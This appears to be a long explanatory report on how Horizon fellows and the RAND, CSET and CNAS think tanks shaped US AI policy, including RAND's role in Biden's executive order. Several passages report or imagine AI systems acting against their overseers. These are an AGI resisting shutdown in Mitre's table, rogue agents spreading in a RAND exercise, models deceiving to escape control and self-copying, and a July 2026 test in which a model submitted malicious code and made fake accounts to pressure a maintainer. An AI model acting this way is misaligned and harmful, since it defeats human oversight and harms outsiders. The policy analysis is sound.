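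The example is straightforward because the company employs the scientist and could profit from her work. Horizon's fellows are paid less directly, since donors fund Horizon and Horizon pays the fellows. The manual doesn't specify whether a benefit to a sponsor's donors counts. If it does, a bill on AI safety would indirectly benefit a donor that wants such bills. A more lenient reading would consider only Horizon, which takes no policy positions, so hardly any bill could benefit it. That reading would also allow a drug company to fund a scientific society that then paid the same scientist to work on the same bill.

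The House Ethics Committee says that fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, and its manual says that House rules technically cannot be enforced against them. The committee recommends that offices get these fellows to agree to House standards anyway. Members can still be faulted for how they use outside help. In the 1995–96 Congress, the committee found that Newt Gingrich had used volunteers inappropriately while assembling a staff to become Speaker.

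The Senate relies more on written agreements and reports. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone from outside government who works full-time in an office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct as an employee would. The office files that agreement with the Senate's Office of Public Records. The fellow's supervisor must also tell the Senate Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much. These reports are due when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves.

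The report for a Horizon fellow would presumably name Horizon as the payer, but not Horizon's donors. Rule 41 neither requires the committee to publish the reports nor restricts the subjects a fellow may cover. The code that fellows agree to follow does include conflict-of-interest rules, which generally bar people from using an official position for personal gain, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest*. A fellow who helped a company he owned shares in could break these rules, but one who promoted a donor's favourite policy might gain nothing personally.

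Better-paid Senate fellows must also disclose their own finances. The threshold was a salary of $132,552 in 2021, according to Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021). Horizon pays mid-level fellows $130,000, just below even the 2021 threshold, so they may not have to file unless the benefits payment counts as salary. A senior fellow paid $190,000 would almost certainly have to file.

### What are fellows known to have done?

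In autumn 2023 Politico approached the offices that had Horizon fellows and published their answers. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a Horizon fellow. In September Schumer held an AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers. Photographs from inside the meeting show the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices.

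Heinrich's office said that the senator decides policy and that the fellow always works under senior aides and legislative staff. Rounds's office did not reply. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity. Young's office said the fellow had a limited role in AI policy and was concentrating on the senator's work as a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

The fellow in Richard Blumenthal's office was a more awkward case, having come directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal was working with Josh Hawley on a plan to make companies get a licence for work on advanced AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, but said that the senator makes his own decisions and puts consumers ahead of industry.

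The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly dealt with matters arising from the CHIPS and Science Act, parts of which concern AI research. The committee later hired that fellow full-time.

Politico concluded that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. This is plausible, because an Open Philanthropy web page had said that fellows would draft legislation and educate members, but Politico did not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow. The offices' assurances are just as hard to check, because an aide can supervise a fellow closely and still depend on the fellow to explain the subject.

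The Washington Examiner found descriptions of two fellows' work in Horizon's own publicity. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work that included "supporting export controls". The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, researched whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to continue working in government.

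The Examiner also looked at Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had a Horizon fellow in his office. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. While the fellow was there, his office had also worked with Elizabeth Warren's to draft letters about Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. He could easily have reached the same position without the fellow, since national security hawks, like many effective altruists, favour export controls.

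If fellows did contribute to this work, they helped bring to officials a scenario that was partly about a race with China. Most criticism of Horizon has concerned a different scenario, in which advanced AI threatens human survival.

### Does Horizon choose people who fear catastrophe?

The dispute over selection began with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, when the fellowship was still its project. Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme was willing to consider people who shared the grant-maker's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also wrote that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share any particular worldview or affiliation. By October 2023 Politico could no longer find this language on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

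Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they do not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, added that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently. He also said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

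The 2022 document is compatible with these statements if its sentence on catastrophic risks was meant as an invitation. It still told possible applicants what the funder cared about, and people who shared those concerns were probably more likely to apply. The cohort could therefore end up more worried about catastrophe than technologists in general, even if the selection panel ignored applicants' beliefs.

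Something similar may still happen through advertising. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". But Horizon also advertises to people with no connection to the movement. Binghamton University reprinted its latest notice for students, Rutgers University lists the fellowship on its jobs site, and Ogar (2025), in *Horizon Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)*, announced the previous round on a general site for scholarships and fellowships.

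Some evidence suggests that fellows disagree with one another. The Examiner reported that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. A source close to Horizon, who may have wanted to protect it, told the paper that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The published essays are stronger evidence, but a few sceptics may not be typical of fellows, and neither side has produced a survey of applicants and fellows that would show what most of them think.

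### Recusal, disclosure and the case for fellows

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funding organisation has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain.

This would go further than the House rule because it would cover the interests of the sponsor's donors, including their policy aims as well as their profits. In 2023, it could have kept a Horizon fellow funded by Open Philanthropy away from most AI legislation, the work an AI fellow was there to do. Applied consistently, it would also have kept the AAAS fellows away from AI bills, since AI companies had helped to pay for those fellows. A narrower rule could bar a fellow only from bills on which a major donor has taken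 a public position. That would leave most technical work open, though someone would have to track the donors' positions.

Stretton overstated the case in describing Horizon's programme as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress. Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, and Moskovitz had promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine denied that money motivated the funders or their grantees. The description fits the AAAS group somewhat better, because some of its fellows had worked in the industry and companies supplied some of the programme's funds, though only about a third.

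David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. He thought using Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. As a comparison, he imagined the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

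His proposal would take little work to carry out. The Senate already collects the name of each fellow's payer and the amount paid, so it would only need to add the names of the sponsor's main donors and publish the information. The House manual's only disclosure guidance is that a sponsor should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Disclosure would let colleagues and reporters take the donor into account, though it would not stop a fellow from promoting the donor's views. Horizon already names its fellows and their placements on its website, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

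Defenders of the fellowships reply that many offices would otherwise have no expert. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…* that no aide employed directly by a House member appears to work only on AI. Without a fellow, a legislative assistant would write the memo, with less time for AI and usually less technical knowledge. Zwetsloot argues that offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them.

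The argument would be stronger if fellows went mainly to offices that lacked help. In autumn 2023 Heinrich and Rounds, who were already among the senators most active on AI, each had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow. Rounds also has a TechCongress fellow in 2026. Fellows pick their hosts and prefer offices where they can work on important bills, so they tend to go to members who already care about AI.

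The House rules also make this defence harder to sustain, because they allow outside-paid fellowships on the understanding that the fellow benefits more than the office does. If an office depends on a fellow as its only AI expert, the arrangement is harder to describe as mainly educational.

The people who run the fellowships and their critics agree that Congress should employ more experts itself. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) calls for Congress to rebuild its in-house technical staff. Zwetsloot has said he hopes programmes like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The fellow would work alongside the legislative aide who already covers AI.

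## Which AI futures have RAND, CSET and CNAS put before officials?

Since 2023, experts from the RAND Corporation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have described to officials futures with AI-assisted pandemics, automated cyberattacks, a lost race with China and AI systems that people can no longer control. They have not agreed on which of these is the most urgent. All three think tanks have received grants from Open Philanthropy. RAND has done research on national security for about 75 years and manages four research centres for the federal government, three of them for the Defense Department. CSET opened at Georgetown University in 2019, and CNAS works mainly on defence and foreign policy.

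The people who testified for RAND and CSET in 2023 had all worked at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for the intelligence agencies. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had run it. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had managed research programmes there, and Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, had set up one of its offices. Matheny was also CSET's founding director, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Their shared background may partly explain why they presented most of their scenarios as national security problems.

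### What RAND's president told Congress in 2023

Matheny spoke to at least four congressional committees in the first half of 2023. On 28 February he told the House Intelligence Committee about two threats, synthetic biology and AI, in remarks published by RAND (2023). Eight days later, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he warned the Senate Homeland Security Committee of new cyberweapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons, and noted that China wants to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

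He proposed eight actions to the senators. One was more spending on biodefence, in case someone uses AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature. The other seven dealt with cybersecurity, technical standards, regulation, intelligence on foreign rivals, the government's purchases of AI, tracking AI hardware and recruiting experts.

On 19 April Matheny appeared before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, where Senator Eric Schmitt asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Matheny said he feared that someone would use AI to develop cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defences, according to the committee's transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thought the most likely source was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence*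 (2023), he therefore asked for export controls on the best AI chips. He also asked that companies report any cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips and any very large training run, the process of building a model from data.

Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Matheny replied that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" and that he wanted democracies to keep their lead. The other two witnesses, from the defence technology companies Palantir and Shift5, also opposed a pause.

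In June Matheny told the House Science Committee that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that safety testing would win customers' trust and so help American companies. He asked for many of the precautions he had proposed in April, but now gave a commercial reason for them.

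### The licensing proposal

At the April hearing, Joe Manchin, who chaired the subcommittee, asked what Congress could learn from its slow response to the internet. Matheny answered that "we need a licensing regime" for AI developers, an idea that was not in his written statement. Under it, companies could not freely share models above a certain size and capability, and would have to guarantee their security before deploying them. Manchin then asked all three witnesses, including one from Palantir, which sells AI to the military, to put together a small team and send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days.

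On the same day, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", Politico reported that October. Alstott called the document "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he had wanted to keep the document private because it was not final.

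The general idea was no secret, because RAND's president, Matheny, was recommending it in an open hearing, though the shared date does not prove that he and Alstott coordinated. The details were private, and in licensing the details determine which companies need permission and who can refuse it. Forty aides is also a large audience compared with the five senators who attended the hearing where Alstott testified that September. Anyone could read and dispute his testimony, but companies and critics who had not received the April proposal could not object to it while aides were considering it.

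The public version that came closest to a licensing plan was Alstott's written testimony of 19 September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). It would have worked in stages:

1. The owner of a computing cluster with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips would report it to the government and check the identity of anyone who used it for a very large computation.
2. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier model, would have to protect it from theft.
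3. Independent assessors would examine the project before training, at regular intervals during it, and again before release.
4. If they found the model insufficiently safe, the company could have to hold it back until it had fixed the problem.

Alstott compared the third stage to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The power to stop a release would have worked much like licensing, though he did not call it that. His threshold for clusters was ten times the one Matheny had suggested to the House Science Committee in June, so it would have covered fewer companies. Two other proposals dealt with made-to-order DNA, and another would have let companies and the government share information about safety problems confidentially. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, later wrote that all six proposals had been included in President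 Biden's executive order on AI.

Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, has also advocated licences for advanced AI, according to Politico. CNAS told the outlet that it takes no institutional positions. At the September hearing, Murdick suggested a licence for users, like a driver's licence, which would show that the holder had learned when to trust a model and when not to.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would burden the richest companies and so favour start-ups, whose models are less dangerous. Who is right depends largely on the threshold. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted a small firm with a modest model, but a start-up trying to catch up with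 OpenAI would have needed the same approval as OpenAI, with far less money to pay for it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

Congress has not adopted the idea. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. One of them, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

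### Could a chatbot help someone start a pandemic?

Alstott also claimed in his September testimony that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He added that, without safeguards, better models would lower the barriers until one person could kill millions.

Murdick spoke next and disagreed, telling senators that the information barrier was already extremely low (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). In his written testimony, Murdick (2023) called chatbots a "convenient tool" that puts information in context, and said recent press coverage might have exaggerated the threat.

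Alstott and Murdick disagreed about what stops an attacker. Alstott told the senators that information had been the last barrier to biological weapons, since living cells can do the manufacturing. If that is right, a chatbot that explains things well is dangerous. Murdick thought the information was already easy to find and the government should concentrate on physical materials and experiments. But both wanted a law requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders, so a senator could support that recommendation without deciding who was right.

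The hearing transcript suggests that Alstott's message had less effect than Politico reported. Politico wrote that it "landed with its intended audience", and quoted Mitt Romney's comment that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Romney had described himself as more terrified than hopeful about AI in his opening statement, before any witness spoke. Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, said in hers that Congress was neglecting catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted terrorism. Romney was also responding to all three witnesses, including Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had talked about armed drones, engineered pathogens and faked video. The exchange fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that outside experts mostly help legislators pursue what already concerns them.

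Romney also said he had understood about half of the recommendations, and that "maybe that is an overstatement". He doubted senators could draft a bill with safeguards for each stage of AI development. If he was right, they would have to rely on aides and outside experts for the details.

Alstott made his claim before RAND had finished testing it. When Hassan asked about the risk, Alstott said RAND was comparing teams with and without AI, and that he could not discuss the intermediate results. According to a footnote, RAND's testimony is not a research publication, the category to which RAND applies its formal quality checks.

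The experiment was a red-team study, in which people play the part of an attacker. RAND's interim report came out later in 2023. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, says that AI could produce concerning text but leaves the practical effect to future research. Walsh (2024) described the full design in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND recruited 15 groups of three people and asked each to plan one of four types of biological attack. Every group could use the internet. For each type of attack, two groups also had AI help, each from a different chatbot, for a total of eight groups with AI.

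In its January 2024 summary of a bioterrorism study, RAND concluded that the existing generation of language models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. None of the groups in the study produced a viable plan, according to an online forum post titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

That result does not support the claim Alstott made four months earlier, at least if "assisting" means making an attack more likely to succeed. But the study was too small to rule out modest help, and the results depended partly on who was in each group. Walsh pointed out that the groups only wrote plans, so RAND may have overstated its finding when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

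RAND led its policy newsletter with the study, under the headline *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The forum post's writer wanted to publicise the negative finding because they had earlier passed on more worrying claims, including in a monthly effective altruism newsletter.

Later that year, researchers including some from RAND returned to the danger in *Nature*. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) opens with tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. These tests are closer to Murdick's concern about practical work than the planning exercise was. The article is compatible with RAND's negative result, which covered only the models available in 2023.

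### Five problems for the Pentagon

By 2025 RAND was presenting a wider set of futures. On 25 March, RAND researcher Jim Mitre testified to the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. His statement, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), summarised a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd.

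Mitre asked the senators to imagine that, within a few years, an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. He then set out five problems.

| Problem | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so complete that its enemy cannot retaliate in kind |
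| Systemic shifts | Power moves to the countries that adopt AGI best, which may not be the ones that build it first |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches untrained people through the steps of making a dangerous weapon |
| Artificial entities | An AGI acts against its designers' intentions and resists attempts to turn it off |
| Instability | Countries race to build AGI, misread one another's progress and start a conflict |

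Three of the five problems are mainly about rivalry between countries. The third is a more cautious version of Alstott's scenario, since Mitre noted that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it. Only the fourth is about loss of control. Mitre suggested that the five could serve as a checklist for the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. He did not ask for licensing or any other new law.

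Another RAND report described eight possible worlds after AGI, and a RAND newsletter summarised three of them. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals, especially China, grow stronger. In "The New '90s", centralised development leaves the United States far ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", AGI development stops after a large-scale malfunction. A reader of all three would find reasons to speed up AGI development, to centralise it and to stop it.

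### Officials play out a crisis

RAND also has officials role-play AI crises in tabletop exercises. On its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND says it has run hundreds of these exercises for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners.

A typical exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. RAND chooses 10 to 16 players for their careers and knowledge. They usually play the senior officials of the National Security Council, while a facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor. The players receive a briefing on a crisis, ask questions and discuss what to recommend to the president. A second briefing then changes the situation, and they discuss it again.

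*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which opens with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals caused the attack and are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was an AI that had already spread this far. To prepare, they called for experts who could rapidly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, backups for essential services such as water and power, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

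The other scenarios covered a race with China and a pandemic. In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

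The pandemic scenario, Viral Uplift, begins with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists.

The exercises do not show how likely the crises are. Players of Robot Insurgency did not have to judge whether AI agents could spread across the world, because they learned in the second briefing that it had happened. Their call for better preparation followed partly from that premise. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as preparation under uncertainty. They expect the government to make most AGI policy in response to crises, so they argue that officials should practise.

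The exercises could still affect what officials worry about. Two hours spent dealing with a rogue AI may make that danger easier to picture than an unfair benefits decision. RAND set out to learn what information, abilities and plans the players wanted, so its findings do not show whether they left more worried. In Two Moonshots, players took the same briefing as a reason for opposite policies, which gives some reason to doubt that the exercises affect everyone in the same way.

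RAND's experts also meet legislators outside hearings and exercises. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting on AGI attended by two House Democrats, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, a sponsor of the latest bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions discussed misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and loss of control with them. The participants broadly agreed that the risks could be serious, but they were uncertain about the timing, and the term "AGI" remained contested.

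### How much of the advice concerns China, defence or present harms?

China or national defence comes up in most of this work, even when the main subject is catastrophe. Matheny's April testimony combined chip controls with fears about bioweapons, and Two Moonshots depends on a Chinese programme. Of the testimonies, Alstott's dealt most directly with mass death, and all its proposals were meant to reduce catastrophic threats.

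RAND studies harms that already exist as well as catastrophic risks. Cruz's letter complained about its work on existing harms, which includes a 2023 report on false information in virtual worlds, a 2024 paper on how AI could spread misinformation, and research contracts from the Department of Homeland Security. Cruz saw this research as support for government censorship.

CSET told senators more about present harms. In September 2023, Murdick's examples included AI making phishing messages more convincing, helping drug makers avoid detection, and helping human traffickers lie more effectively to their victims. He recommended that companies report harmful incidents, that auditors check AI systems, and that the government examine algorithms already used in criminal sentencing. When Romney asked how much time there was, Murdick said there was none to lose in collecting reports of current harms.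 He said "I think we got some time there" about a system like Skynet, the murderous AI in the Terminator films.

When Murdick testified alongside Alstott, he addressed AI's long-term risks mainly to argue that other problems should come first, though Politico described him as having testified on those risks. He called superintelligence a more "nebulous" threat and wanted researchers to monitor it in case that changed. Three months earlier, Murdick (2023) had told the House Science Committee that Congress should work on speeding up innovation, limiting authoritarian governments' misuse of AI, and keeping users safe. CSET has since studied automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, which could make powerful AI arrive sooner.

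CNAS issued a primer on AI and catastrophe in 2024. In February of that year, testimony from CNAS (2024) examined how China's armed forces plan to use AI, what might prevent them from succeeding, and the risks for US-China relations. Any of the three think tanks could therefore brief an aide on China without mentioning human extinction.

### How had their claims turned out by late 2026?

Much of the testimony consists of warnings with no date attached, which events can hardly contradict. A few claims were specific enough to check.

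**AI could already help cause a pandemic (Alstott, September 2023).** RAND's own experiment did not support this claim for the models of the time. Later models are far more capable, and companies now treat the danger as real. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one model. The public version has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can apply for the other. This precaution does not show how much the model would help an attacker. It is too early to judge Alstott's larger warning that a lone attacker could eventually kill millions.

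Murdick testified in September 2023 that language models were unlikely to be a priority for China, which proved wrong. He reasoned that the Communist Party would distrust software that might say something about Tiananmen Square, and would prefer surveillance tools. The party did want control, but Chinese companies built powerful language models anyway. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported in July 2026 that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In December, Amazon released a model as an American alternative to Chinese ones, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

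**A model might soon match a million top programmers (Mitre, March 2025).** Mitre posed this scenario as a question for planners, and part of it has come true. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). On some newer tasks, the best public models succeed half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR tested individual tasks, so this falls short of a million elite programmers available on demand, but it is much closer to Mitre's scenario than a sceptical senator might have expected in March 2025.

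**There was still time before AI acted on its own (Murdick, September 2023).** Murdick was talking about a superintelligent system that could act in both the digital and the physical world, and he gave no date, so his remark can't be shown to be wrong. But AI systems have begun to act on their own in smaller ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and the test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Robot Insurgency imagines something much larger, but officials no longer have to rely entirely on fiction to discuss an AI that attacks outsiders.

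**An international pause would be almost impossible to verify (Matheny, April 2023).** This remains untested. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request suggests that adequate tools did not yet exist, so Matheny's doubts still look reasonable, though the signatories evidently thought the problem could be solved.

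## How much of the 2023 executive order on AI came from RAND?

RAND probably influenced parts of section 4 of President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with safety and security. But Ted Cruz was wrong to claim that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott gave the Senate. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, 41 days after Alstott testified. The order is the best-documented case of a think tank's AI scenarios reaching federal policy, though the drafts RAND wrote for the White House do not appear to be public.

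Section 4 takes up about eight of the 36 pages of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register. Even if RAND had written all of Section 4, most of the order would have come from elsewhere.

### What section 4 required

The main rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition gives three examples of such a threat, each a short AI scenario. A model might help an untrained person make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It might also find and exploit software flaws automatically, or use deception to escape human control.

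The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring companies to report:

- their plans to train such a model, and how they would protect the training from attackers
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Until Commerce set its own limits, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The general threshold was aimed at future models, as was the same figure in Alstott's testimony.

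Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes it as a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Section 4 did not require a company to get permission for anything, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model.

The rules on made-to-order DNA worked through research funding. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders and customers. Agencies that fund biological research then had another 180 days to make their grant recipients buy only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore the framework.

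### What did RAND do?

Days before Biden signed the order, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told his staff that RAND had helped the White House draft it, Politico reported in December 2023. Cruz repeated this in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. According to Cruz's summary of the article, Alstott and other RAND employees gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

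Some retellings exaggerated RAND's role. DailyAI wrote in *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) that RAND's work had included drafting the final documents. Even Cruz, who was trying to show that RAND had too much influence, claimed only that it had supplied drafts.

RAND has described its role more modestly. In 2023 a spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Two years later RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis because policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*). These statements are compatible with Matheny's remark to his staff if Alstott and his colleagues did the work. In neither statement, as reported, did RAND deny giving the White House written text.

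Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on biological threats, told VentureBeat that he and his centre had not been directly involved in the order or aware of it. He thought their work might have indirectly influenced parts of the order unrelated to security. Nevo's denial does not cover Alstott, who worked elsewhere in RAND, although the two had co-written a report on protecting model weights.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to respond. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* lists his five requests, which asked about every meeting with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023 and for all documents and research RAND had given the government since January 2021. Those records could show who proposed what and when. RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

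The letter was also partly a campaign document. Cruz wrote it less than two months before the presidential election, called Kamala Harris the "AI Czar", and presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. None of Alstott's six recommendations concerns speech or misinformation, so they do not support the censorship charge. Section 4 of the order asked agencies to develop ways to label AI-generated images and video, but Alstott had not proposed that.

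### Alstott's six recommendations compared with the order

The table compares each recommendation in Alstott's written testimony with section 4, the part in which Cruz said RAND had been most involved.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report large clusters. Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. No security standard for clusters | Partly matched |
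| Companies protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft | The same threshold, but companies only have to report what protection they have | Partly matched |
| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Companies report the results of red-team tests. No independent assessment of each model and no power to delay one | Absent |
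| Companies and government get a safe harbour in which to share safety problems | No safe harbour | Absent |
| Sellers of made-to-order DNA, and of machines that make it, check who their customers are | Customer screening, enforced through conditions on federal research money | Partly matched |
| Suppliers screen genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Screening under the same framework, with no minimum length | Partly matched |

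Section 4 therefore partly matches four of the six recommendations and lacks the other two. Cruz's claim is closer to the truth if any overlap in subject counts, because section 4 also deals with safety testing. Even then, it has no safe harbour. The nearest equivalent is an advisory board to help the Department of Homeland Security with AI security and incident response.

The 10^26 threshold is the most specific match. But Alstott wanted to make companies prevent theft, while Biden's order only made them describe their defences, so a company with poor security could comply by reporting it.

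The order's threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, was also higher than Alstott's. Reaching it in 2023 required between 25,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A company with 15,000 of them would have had to report its cluster under Alstott's plan but not under the order.

The most important omission is independent assessment that could hold back a model, the part of Alstott's plan that most resembled licensing. Section 4 left open the possibility of something similar later by directing the Department of Homeland Security to recommend to the president how the government might regulate models that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, including through required safety evaluations.

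The gap may have a legal explanation. A president can give orders only under powers granted by the Constitution or Congress, and a general power to block AI releases would probably have needed a new law. Alstott was addressing senators, who could pass one. RAND's advice to the White House may have been milder than his testimony, so the comparison cannot show how much of RAND's drafting survived.

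Section 4 also covered dangers that Alstott's testimony hardly mentioned. He warned of "progressively more general intelligence" but did not describe an AI system escaping human control. The order included that danger in its definition and called for companies to report any early tests of whether a model could copy itself.

### Who else was proposing these ideas?

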